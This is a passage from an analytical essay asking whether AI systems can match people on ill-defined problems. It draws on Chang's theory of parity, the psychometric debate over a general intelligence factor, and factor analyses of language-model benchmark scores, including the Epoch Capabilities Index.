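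Some comparisons may have no winner under any standard. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, imagines a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, with the details filled in so that neither seems better. If the two careers were equal, any small improvement to one would make it better than the other. But adding $1,000 to the lawyer's pay improves the legal career without making it seem better than the philosophical one. If that is right, the original careers were not equal, even though neither was better.

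Chang argues against the reply that one career is better, or the two are equal, and people can't tell which. She starts with a case where ignorance is hard to believe. Someone who tastes a coffee and a tea and likes neither more than the other already knows everything relevant, and a slightly more fragrant tea need not taste better than the coffee. Chang accepts that people don't have this kind of authority over which career is better. For judgements like that, she describes an appointments committee that studies the work of two philosophers at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She argues that this careful study gives the committee positive evidence that there is no winner.

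Some philosophers say the two options in such cases are incomparable, and others say that "better" is vague and these are borderline cases. Chang calls the options "on a par", which she considers a fourth relation in addition to better, worse and equally good. To argue that they are still comparable, she supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a long line of sculptors, from Michelangelo down to the hopeless Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. If no single small step can make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. *Parity and Comparability* objects that the premise about small steps may assume what Chang needs to prove.

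Whether such options are called "on a par" or "incomparable" makes little difference to the claim about AI. If law and philosophy are on a par for someone, or incomparable, a system that recommends law has not given a better answer than a friend who recommends philosophy. It might still explain the options better. But if many ill-defined problems are like this, even a superintelligence could not give better answers than people to all of them.

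The word "match" also becomes harder to use. If it means "at least as good as", the system doesn't match the friend, though it isn't worse either. If it means "not worse than", an improved version of the system may still only match the friend, just as the higher-paid legal career still isn't better than the philosophical one. A small improvement would break a tie on a test of proofs, but here it might not make the system better than the friend.

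Numerical scores cannot show this possibility, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. When the median system and C both score 60 for advice, they look equally good in the table whether or not they are. Chang's later article *Parity, interval value, and choice* argues that giving each answer a range of scores instead of a single number would not solve the problem, because ranges cannot represent parity.

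Some comparisons are still clear. Mozart was a better artist than a talentless sculptor, even though nobody has a formula for weighing music against sculpture. People can also see that betting the family savings on a horse is bad advice without having a theory of the good life. A system could therefore outperform people on ill-defined problems by giving clearly bad answers less often. Suppose judges compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one from the system and one from a person, and find the system's answer clearly better in 25, clearly worse in 10, and neither in 65. The system would have a real advantage even though most of the comparisons had no winner. If the judges had to pick a winner every time, guesses and preferences about style in the 65 unclear cases could outweigh the 35 clear ones.

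### What a fair test needs

Judges should not know which answers came from a person. In the study by Si and colleagues, neither the reviewers nor the researchers who carried out the ideas knew their source. Jaffe and Sherburn used a separate AI to write the code for every experiment and did not tell it whether a human or a model was giving the instructions. Blinding is harder for personal advice, because a chatbot's style can reveal the source. An editor could put both sets of advice into the same format, though this would remove any benefit of the conversation itself.

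Several judges should assess each answer independently, and the researchers should publish how often the judges agree. If agreement is low, adding judges will make the average score more precise, but it won't show that there was a right answer to find. Readers also need to know who the humans in the comparison were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for reporting their number, qualifications and how the researchers recruited them.

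Researchers should fix the standard of success before they see any results, as Si and colleagues did by registering their design and hypotheses in advance. But fixing the standard can conflict with the purpose of the test. Jaffe and Sherburn fixed both the problem and the score, which turned open-ended research into something close to a well-defined problem. When a problem has to stay ill-defined, researchers can instead fix the judging procedure: who judges, what question they answer, when they answer it, and how to count cases with no winner.

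People and AI systems should have the same time and tools, but this is hard to arrange. Jaffe and Sherburn gave both sides 40 hours on the same type of processor and 120 hours overall. The experts could not use AI to design experiments, and the limit on processor time did not count the computing the AI systems used for their own reasoning. The best system still cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts, and Jaffe and Sherburn expect that equal spending could improve the AI results substantially.

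Finally, researchers should check results again later, because early effects can fade. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), one session with a chatbot reduced people's distress compared with a control group, but the difference was smaller after a month than after a week. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that AI designed to seek a relationship with its users made them feel better at first but did not improve their psychological and social health over a month.

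To test advice on choosing a research question, researchers could randomly assign several hundred doctoral students to get written advice from either an AI system or an experienced supervisor. Both advisers would see the same file and have the same number of hours. Blinded panels would compare the advice immediately, the students would judge it after a year, and other panels would assess the finished theses. The theses would take at least three years, and by then the AI system's developer would have replaced it several times.

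## Whether human intelligence is one quantity

Most of us have known someone who seemed clever at whatever they tried, which is partly why it is natural to expect a machine that excels at testable problems to be good at other things too. Psychologists have studied how people's abilities are correlated for more than a century. They agree on the main statistical finding but disagree about what causes it, and they have much less evidence about ill-defined problems.

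### The positive manifold

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared how schoolchildren ranked on very different abilities. At a village school he tested how well 24 children could tell apart musical pitches, shades and weights, and he collected rankings of their intelligence. At a boys' preparatory school he had exam results in four subjects, which he adjusted for age, and rankings for musical talent and pitch discrimination.

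A correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they put everyone in the same order, 0 if they have nothing to do with each other, and −1 if one reverses the other. Spearman found these correlations at the preparatory school:

| | Classics | English | French | Mathematics | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 | | | | |
| French | 0.83 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 | | |
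| Music | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.51 | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, averaging 0.61. Boys who did well in Latin and Greek even tended to be better at hearing which of two notes was higher. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* (2023), researchers have replicated it many times across cultures and populations.

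A general factor, or g, condenses such a table into one number per person. The simplest method rescales every test to have a variance (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 1, then finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most total variance. Spearman's six rankings have a total variance of 6, and the best weighted sum accounts for about 4.1 of it, or 68%. A test's correlation with the general factor is called its loading, which is highest here for classics and lowest for music. In modern intelligence tests, g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021).

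The rest of the variance has a structure too. Wilhelm and Schroeders describe in *Intelligence* how John Carroll reanalysed 461 data sets and found a three-level hierarchy. The bottom level contains many specific abilities. The middle level contains eight broad ones: reasoning about new problems (fluid intelligence), acquired knowledge (crystallised intelligence), short-term memory, long-term retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, processing speed and reaction speed. The top level is g, which appears because these eight abilities also correlate with each other.

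Whether intelligence is one ability or many therefore depends partly on the level of detail. Someone can have a good memory and poor spatial skills and still have a meaningful overall score. But this kind of hierarchy describes differences between people, and it doesn't show that anyone's mind contains a part that corresponds to the top level.

### A summary need not be a cause

Psychologists use "g" both for a statistical summary of test scores and for something in a person that causes those scores. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. If several cheap thermometers all read high, the likely cause is that the air is hot. An economic index also summarises many measurements, but it doesn't cause any company to do well. Spearman's original wording allowed either view,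 since he attributed the correlations to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to imitate test scores and got the pattern of correlations that Spearman had taken as evidence for general ability. He concluded that Spearman's data were consistent both with general ability and with its absence. He later developed this into the sampling model, in which each test draws on a sample of many small mental components.

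Suppose there are 100 independent components, and each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. A person's score is the sum of their strengths on those 60. Each component in one test has a 60% chance of being in another, so two tests share 60 × 0.6 = 36 components on average. If all the components vary equally between people, the correlation between two tests is the number of shared components divided by the number in each test, which is 36/60 = 0.6.

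With four such tests, each correlating at 0.6 with the others, the total variance is 4. The plain sum of the four scores has a variance of 4 + 12 × 0.6 = 11.2, because there are four variances of 1 and each of the six pairs of tests counts twice. The method requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1, so each test gets a weight of ½, which reduces the variance to 11.2/4 = 2.8. The first factor therefore accounts for 70% of the total variance (2.8 of 4).

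A psychologist who saw only these scores would find a strong general factor. Spearman's model, with a single common cause and a loading of about 0.77 for every test, would fit the correlations perfectly even though the example contains no single cause. The factor roughly measures the total strength of a person's components. The correlations also could not be negative, because any two sets of 60 components out of 100 share at least 20.

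*Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* (2021) quotes van Bork and colleagues' point that any data with a positive manifold will support a general factor model, whether or not a general factor produced them. Spearman could still be right, but anyone who thinks g is a cause needs evidence beyond the correlations. Thomson pressed this argument for decades. *A gaggle of g's*, which is critical of his side, describes the dispute as a "fusillade" from Thomson and his supporters rather than a debate.

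### Abilities that help each other grow

In the sampling model, tests correlate because they share components. Van der Maas and colleagues propose a different explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out separate and come to correlate because they help each other develop. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, which makes it easier to work out what new words mean.

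They borrow an equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself, which depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

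Suppose vocabulary and reasoning each add a third of their own level to the other. A child with a limit of 8 for both ends up at 12 for both. A child with a limit of 12 for vocabulary and 8 for reasoning ends up at 16.5 for vocabulary and 13.5 for reasoning, so the advantage in vocabulary raises reasoning by 1.5. If the two limits vary equally and independently across children, the final levels correlate at 0.6, as in the sampling example, and again there is no common cause.

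Some direct evidence supports mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with g as the cause. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) replicated the result in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Both studies covered only two abilities, so they don't show that mutualism produces the whole positive manifold.

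Van der Maas and colleagues describe Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory as a new version of Thomson's sampling model. In this version, each test draws on some processes specific to its subject and on some general executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Nearly every test needs executive processes, so people who are weak in them do badly on many tests. For example, someone who loses track of a geometry question will get it wrong however much geometry they know. The theory comes closer than Thomson's to proposing a common cause, but that cause is a group of processes, not one quantity.

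### The case for a common cause

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who both defended g as something real, objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g. This is a problem for the simplest sampling model, in which two narrow tests that each drew on only 10 of the 100 components would share one on average and correlate at 0.1. Spearman had already noticed something similar with pitch discrimination, which he called a "single monotonous act" but which correlated at 0.94 with general intelligence after he corrected for measurement error. He had to estimate part of that correction because he had measured the boys' pitch discrimination only once.

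Jensen and Eysenck also pointed out that some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust, though they have a rival theory to defend. Even if the findings hold up, process overlap theory could explain some of them, because a narrow test can still demand a lot of attention.

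Gilles Gignac raises a separate objection to mutualism. He argues that if abilities come to correlate by helping each other grow, correlations should be weak in small children, but that g is stable from about age three. Van der Maas and a colleague have replied that he misstates what their model predicts.

The main weakness of the case for a common cause is that nobody has established what the cause is. Researchers have suggested brain size, working memory and how fast the brain processes information, among other things, but none has won general acceptance. Jensen himself called g only "a biologically based variable". It may also be wrong to look for a single explanation, since van der Maas and colleagues allow that a central process, sampling and mutualism could all contribute.

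Each explanation predicts something different about ill-defined problems. If a single cause improves all thinking, it should help people both solve equations and choose a career. On the sampling model, intelligence helps with choosing a career only to the extent that the choice uses the same components as the tests. On the mutualism model, people who do well on the tests would tend to choose careers well only if the abilities involved had helped each other develop.

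### Does g reach ill-defined problems?

Mastroianni accepts the positive manifold but thinks psychologists have misread it. He argues in Experimental History that tests of French, mathematics and music look varied but consist entirely of well-defined problems, so Spearman discovered only that people differ in their skill at well-defined problems. He has a point about the tests, since Wilhelm and Schroeders note that test designers prefer questions with objectively correct answers, and that these are very difficult to establish for essays or for understanding emotions. The positive manifold is therefore mostly evidence about well-defined problems. Researchers have to test separately whether g extends to ill-defined ones.

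In an early attempt to relate common sense to general intelligence, Spearman asked the two oldest children at a village school, separately, to rank the others for "sharpness and common sense out of school". After correcting for error, he put the correlation between the two at 0.98. Taken at face value, this makes everyday judgement and academic ability almost the same thing. But the raters had grown up with the other children and presumably knew who did well in lessons, which could have influenced their rankings. The 0.98 figure also depends heavily on the correction, since the different rankings of intelligence correlated at only about 0.55 before it.

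In *Cognitive Processes in Well-Defined and Ill-Defined Problem-Solving* (1995), Schraw, Dunkle and Bendixen found, as they had predicted, that people's performance on well-defined problems was independent of their performance on ill-defined ones. The well-defined problems had a single guaranteed solution, while the ill-defined problems had several solutions, none of them guaranteed. People's beliefs about knowledge, such as whether it is certain, were related to their performance only on the ill-defined problems.

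This is the most direct support for Mastroianni's view. The link with beliefs suggests that the scores on ill-defined problems were not just noise, but it may partly reflect the scoring. If the markers rewarded answers that acknowledged uncertainty, people who think knowledge is uncertain would score well whether or not their solutions were good. It is also hard to establish that two abilities are independent, because a small sample or a crude test can hide a real correlation.

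Bahar and Maker (2015), in *Cognitive Backgrounds of Problem Solving*, studied 67 third-grade children at four schools in the Diné (Navajo) Nation. They measured eight abilities, including intelligence, creativity and mathematical knowledge, and used them to predict how well the children did on closed and open-ended mathematics problems. A closed problem might ask what two pencils cost if one costs $2, while an open-ended one might ask for as many problems as possible with the answer 9.

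The eight abilities together explained 48.2% of the variance in scores on closed problems and 32.3% on open-ended ones. With the other abilities held constant, a child one standard deviation higher in intelligence scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on closed problems, which was statistically significant, and 0.21 higher on open-ended ones, which was not. Mathematical knowledge also mattered for closed problems, while creativity and verbal ability mattered for open-ended ones.

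Bahar and Maker conclude that the two kinds of problem require different abilities, but this goes further than their data. They did not test whether 0.34 and 0.21 differ from each other, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.11, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Intelligence and creativity also correlated at 0.44 in these children, which makes their effects hard to separate. Some of the printed statistics are inconsistent. With eight predictors and 67 children, explaining 48.2% of the variance implies an F value of about 6.7, but the paper gives 2.93. The study also compares problems that have one right answer with problems that have many, which is different from comparing well-defined problems with ill-defined ones. Even the open-ended problems had a clear goal, and anyone could check an answer such as 10 − 1 = 9.

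Tests of creativity are less well-defined, since a typical task is to think of as many titles for a story as possible. Bahar and Maker cite earlier correlations of 0.21 to 0.41 between a standard reasoning test and the drawing test they used for creativity. Jaarsveld and Lachmann (2017), in *Intelligence and Creativity in Problem Solving*, cite an estimate that the ability to produce many varied ideas accounts for just under half of the variance in adults' creative potential, more than three times as much as intelligence, which would then account for about 15% at most. Jaarsveld and Lachmann also point out that creativity tests measure how original and numerous the ideas are, but not whether any would work. Anyone choosing a career or a research question also has to tell good ideas from bad ones.

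Jaarsveld and Lachmann add that intelligence tests and creativity tests usually differ in subject matter as well as in how well-defined they are, so a weak correlation between them could come from either difference. They therefore use the same material for both. A common intelligence test shows a grid of nine cells that follows a pattern, with one cell missing. In their Creative Reasoning Task, people get an empty grid and invent a puzzle of this kind for someone else to solve. One score measures the puzzle's logical complexity, and another its originality and variety.

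The complexity score correlated with an ordinary reasoning test, and the originality score with a creativity test. The two scores did not correlate, although the ordinary intelligence and creativity tests did. This suggests that an open task can draw on both reasoning ability and something separate from it. A person good at only one would produce either a dull puzzle that works or an original one that is logically simple.

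### Simulated towns and real jobs

In the early 1980s Dietrich Dörner asked people to act as mayor of a computer-simulated town. Their only goal was to make the town prosper, and they could hire factory workers, raise taxes, build schools and close businesses. Wenke and Frensch (2003), in *Is Success or Failure at Solving Complex Problems Related to Intellectual Ability?*, report his "hotly debated" conclusion that success had nothing to do with IQ. Success seemed to depend on extroversion and self-confidence.

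If this is right, IQ fails to predict success even in a simulation with fixed rules. But each player makes one long sequence of connected decisions, so early luck can affect everything that follows. Players may also have interpreted "prosper" differently. Later research with other simulations has generally found moderate positive correlations between intelligence and success, so it isn't safe to conclude from Dörner's result that the two are unrelated.

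Job performance is closer to what most people care about. Wilhelm and Schroeders say that, of the broad abilities, fluid and crystallised intelligence best predict it. Personnel psychologists have generally found that intelligence tests predict performance better in complex jobs than in simple ones. Many complex jobs involve ill-defined problems, such as deciding which products to develop, so this is some evidence that g helps people solve them. The evidence is indirect because complex jobs also involve more problems that are well defined. A manager who reads accounts quickly but has average judgement about people could still do well overall.

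The United States Air Force Academy wants graduates who can handle problems without an approved solution, so it assessed that ability more specifically. *Educational Outcomes Assessment* describes how assessors scored 436 responses to an ill-defined problem without knowing anything about the students. In preliminary results, the scores correlated less than expected with students' average grades.

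Emotional intelligence, which includes the ability to understand and manage emotions, also provides some evidence. Wilhelm and Schroeders note that correct answers are difficult to determine because what calms one person may upset another. Even so, they report that researchers have fitted some aspects of emotional intelligence into the hierarchy of abilities under g.

### Intelligence and happiness

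Mastroianni's own evidence concerns his main example, how to live a life one likes. If intelligence helped people solve this problem, more intelligent people should be happier. He used 50 years of data from the General Social Survey, which gives Americans a short vocabulary test and asks whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Among 30,346 people, those who did better on the vocabulary test were very slightly less happy (r = −.06). He also cites one meta-analysis that found no relationship between intelligence and happiness, another that found at most a tiny one, and a large British study in which only the lowest scorers were a little less happy than everyone else.

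A correlation of −.06 in such a large sample is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation in happiness. Mastroianni's argument depends only on there being no clear positive correlation.

One reader of the essay objects that happiness is a poor measure of skill at living. Much of the variation in happiness comes from temperament, which is partly genetic. People also want other things, such as money and status, which intelligent people may be better at getting. A surgeon who gives up sleep and free time for work she thinks important may be solving the problem she has set herself and still answer "pretty happy".

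This objection is strong. Suppose skill at living correlates at 0.3 with happiness, because temperament and luck matter more, and intelligence correlates at 0.4 with that skill. If this is the only connection between intelligence and happiness, they will correlate at 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Measuring intelligence with a short vocabulary test, and happiness with a question that has three possible answers, could easily reduce that to 0.06. So even a substantial link between intelligence and skill at living would barely show in these data.

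It would still be positive, and the survey is large enough to distinguish 0.06 from −0.06. This counts slightly in Mastroianni's favour, unless a third factor is lowering the correlation. Spearman's work includes a group of children in which those with sharper senses seemed less intelligent, with a correlation of −0.25. But age was related to the two measures in opposite directions, and once he allowed for it, the correlation became about 0.4. The group was too small to prove much about children, but a third factor could reverse a correlation in a survey in the same way.

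### Weak tests and narrow samples

Unreliable measurement is one of two common problems that make correlations look weaker than they are. Spearman illustrated it by having a man and a woman shoot at the same sequence of numbered bands on a target. The numbers they hit correlated at 0.52, because both often missed. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of these two reliabilities, which gives 0.52/√(0.74 × 0.36) = 1.00. This is correct, since they had aimed at the same bands.

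The other problem is restricted range. If everyone in a study has already passed a demanding selection test, as air force cadets have, they differ less from each other, and the test predicts less about them. Spearman also warned against looking for natural correlations among university students, but his reason was that each student has concentrated on the subjects that suit their own purposes.

Together, the two problems can hide a fairly strong relationship. Suppose skill at ill-defined problems correlates at 0.5 with intelligence, the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9, and the scores on ill-defined problems have a reliability of only 0.4. The observed correlation will then be 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.30. If the sample is also selected so that its intelligence test scores spread only half as widely as the population's, the observed correlation falls to about 0.16. A study would need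 around 150 people to have even a 50% chance of detecting a correlation that small.

So weak correlations in small studies are poor evidence for independence, but they are not evidence of a strong hidden relationship either, because scores on ill-defined problems may be inconsistent even when they are measured well. Someone may give excellent advice about careers and terrible advice about marriage because the two take partly different skills. A correction for unreliability would treat that difference as random error and inflate the correlation. Spearman recognised that his formula could produce impossible values in such cases. He got a corrected correlation of 1.04 for the boys at the preparatory school, and averaged it with a result from another method to reach 1.00.

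This possibility is also a problem for Mastroianni, who divides intelligence into skill at well-defined problems and skill at ill-defined ones. As an example of the second, he praises his grandmother for raising a loving family, carrying on through a tragedy and making perfect pumpkin pie. Nobody has shown that people who are good at one of these things tend to be good at the others. Skill at ill-defined problems could be many separate skills, each related to g to a different degree.

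### Partial overlap

On balance, the evidence suggests that the two kinds of ability partly overlap. Intelligence correlates with creativity, and intelligence tests predict performance in complex jobs. These findings, along with the results for emotional intelligence, make it unlikely that the two are completely independent. But Schraw and colleagues' results, and the finding that an invented puzzle's logical complexity is unrelated to its originality, suggest that they are not a single ability.

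The size of the overlap is uncertain and probably varies with the problem. Most of the studies used only mildly ill-defined tasks, such as inventing a puzzle or running a simulated town. The overlap is plausibly smaller for problems where people disagree about the goal itself, but the happiness data are almost the only evidence on such problems.

Partial overlap is also consistent with the brilliant people with terrible judgement whom Mastroianni describes. One of them is Bobby Fischer, among the greatest chess players in history, who praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust. If the two kinds of ability correlated at 0.4 and both followed a bell curve, about one in seven people in the top 2% on intelligence tests would still be below average at ill-defined problems. Fischer shows that skill at chess does not guarantee good judgement, but his case would not be surprising if the two were moderately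 correlated.

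## Whether the ability of AI systems is one quantity

Psychologists' methods for studying differences between people also work on AI models. A researcher treats each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, the researcher can extract a general factor from the scores, as psychologists do with people's test scores.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, correlated the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. The tests included school mathematics, multiple-choice questions on law and medicine, and everyday scenes that the model had to continue in the most plausible way. All the correlations were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. People's scores on different mental tests typically correlate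 at 0.45 to 0.50.

The tests explain part of this difference. Many had hundreds of questions, which reduces random error and so raises correlations, and the average correlation between the six shortest tests was only 0.63. The tests also covered a narrow range of abilities, with none on spatial ability. But the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test are similarly narrow, and they correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. So ability seems to be more general in these models than in people, at least on this kind of test.

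Ilić and Gignac expected to find four broad abilities beneath the general factor, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. They also left open whether the models have intelligence or only "achievement", meaning acquired knowledge and skill. For example, a student who has memorised every past exam paper may come top in every subject but still struggle when the questions change.

Later studies also found a large general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

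### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis within each period, using every benchmark except graduate-level science:

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

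The fall from 92% to 64% is weak evidence that models were becoming more specialised, because the last period has only four models, and one unusual model among four can change every correlation. Krakauer normally checks a factor by shuffling the scores at random to see how large a factor chance alone would produce. He could not do this for the last period, and he calls the result there only suggestive.

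He has better evidence from the two middle periods, which each include seven models. Across all five benchmarks, the figure fell from 92% to 77% between those periods, and he thinks this shows that developers had begun to build different kinds of model. But with only seven models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.8 runs from about 0.1 to 0.97. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, so some benchmarks may have become too easy to separate the models. No second factor passed the shuffling test in any of the samples large enough to check.

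Krakauer also argues that models trade one skill for another, because most of the correlations that remain after he subtracts the general factor are negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the factor, so what remains of each model's five scores adds up to roughly zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. If the remainders vary by the same amount on every benchmark, their average correlation must be about −0.25. The observed −0.24 is almost exactly what the subtraction would produce by itself, so it is not evidence that a model loses one skill by gaining another.

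Competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). This could mean that AI systems have narrower abilities beneath the general factor, as people do.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, condenses about 40 benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents the result as a way to follow progress for longer than any single benchmark allows, since models eventually score close to 100% on each one. The method comes from educational testing, where it makes students comparable even if they sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives the formula:

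expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three together from the scores alone. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, has a capability of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 has a capability of 150.

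Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can have different slopes. WeirdML and the original ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but scores rise much faster with capability on ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

The formula gives each model only one capability value, so a model that beats another on one benchmark should beat it on all of them, apart from noise. This is often close to the truth. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings on different benchmarks. Benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding, correlate almost as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks of the same type (0.79). The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks, but this is partly circular because the index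 is calculated from them.

A fairer test is whether the index predicts something that Epoch AI did not put into it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When Epoch launched the index, it found that a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that the combined score predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. The index therefore contains information about tasks outside the benchmarks it combines. However, METR's tasks are mostly software problems with automatic scoring, so this test only shows that results on some well-defined problems predict results on others.

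In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component accounted for only about half of the variance in scores, probably because the benchmarks were much more varied than Krakauer's five. A second component was just large enough that it might not be noise. Models that scored high on it were good at long computer tasks but poor at interpreting images and at advanced mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

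### Why models might improve together

Later AI models are better at nearly everything, so scores on different benchmarks correlate partly because of release date. Similarly, reading, arithmetic and shoe size correlate strongly in children aged 5 to 15 if researchers don't adjust for age. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark. When he removed this trend, the general factor's share of the variance on the five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%, so improvement over time explains only part of the factor.

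Models are also less independent of each other than people are. Developers train them on overlapping text from the internet, and many models in public collections are modified copies of others. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and discarded most of them, largely as near-duplicates, but many of the remaining 591 are still related. Larger models, which have more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), also tended to score higher on the general factor (r = 0.54). Greater size may improve many separate abilities at once, much as a richer school might have better teachers in every subject.

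Developers also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models. Suppose one company can afford a separate team to prepare its model for each of 20 benchmarks, while its competitor can afford only a little preparation for each. The first company's model will score higher on all 20, and a general factor will appear even if no team's work helped any other team. Human intelligence tests have a version of this problem because families can pay for tutoring, though children, unlike AI models, aren't designed to do well on tests.

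Epoch describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want models that can do many things. Both would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. Epoch considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch gives somewhat more weight to how much developers spend on training data for particular industries, since they would have less reason to buy it if general training were enough. But they might buy it even if the deep explanation were correct, if specialised training also improved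 other abilities.

The deep explanation supports the claim much more strongly than the contingent one, just as a single cause of g in people would. If the contingent explanation is right, developers would have to work separately on a skill such as choosing research questions, and high benchmark scores would not show that they had succeeded.

Finally, almost all the problems in the batteries have answer keys. Ilić and Gignac define artificial intelligence as the capacity to complete new standardised tasks with "veridical scoring", meaning scoring against correct answers. Epoch's index accepts only scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages made by two models and vote for the one they prefer. Epoch's reason is technical, but the rule excludes one of the few popular benchmarks that depend on people's taste. Mastroianni's complaint that Spearman measured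 only skill at well-defined problems therefore applies to these batteries too.

### Differences between systems and the level of one system

Even a perfect general factor would not show how well any model does on a new task. Five models could score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a set of benchmarks, and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 100 on giving advice. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and the best model on the benchmarks is also the best adviser, but its advice is still very poor. Correlations describe how models differ from each other, so they stay the same if every model's score on a task drops by the same amount.

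Factor analysis cannot detect a weakness that all models share equally, even a severe one. If every model scored 3 on giving advice, the scores would not vary, so there would be no correlation with other tasks to calculate.

Epoch's formula has the same limit, because it predicts a model's score from the benchmark's difficulty. A model with a capability of 160 should score 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150, but only 5% if the difficulty is 190. Epoch can estimate the difficulty only after several models have taken the benchmark. If nobody knows how to score a problem, Epoch can't estimate its difficulty or use the index to predict how well a model will do on it.

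Researchers can check whether the factor extends to unfamiliar tests. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people, adapted for AI. The models' combined results correlated at 0.86 with their averages on ordinary benchmarks, which suggests that the factor extends to these tests to some extent. But results on one of the tests, in which the model completes a pattern of shapes in a picture, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Both figures are imprecise because they come from ten models at most. All three tests have correct answers, so the results don't show whether the factor extends to ill-defined problems.

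### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject any single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as the capacity to do so across a broad range of goals and environments. Any single score depends on how someone divides up and weights the possible goals and environments, so two equally reasonable schemes could give the same system very different scores. Using humans as the standard does not solve this, because humans have a peculiar mix of abilities. For example, they learn languages easily but can hold only a few things in mind at once.

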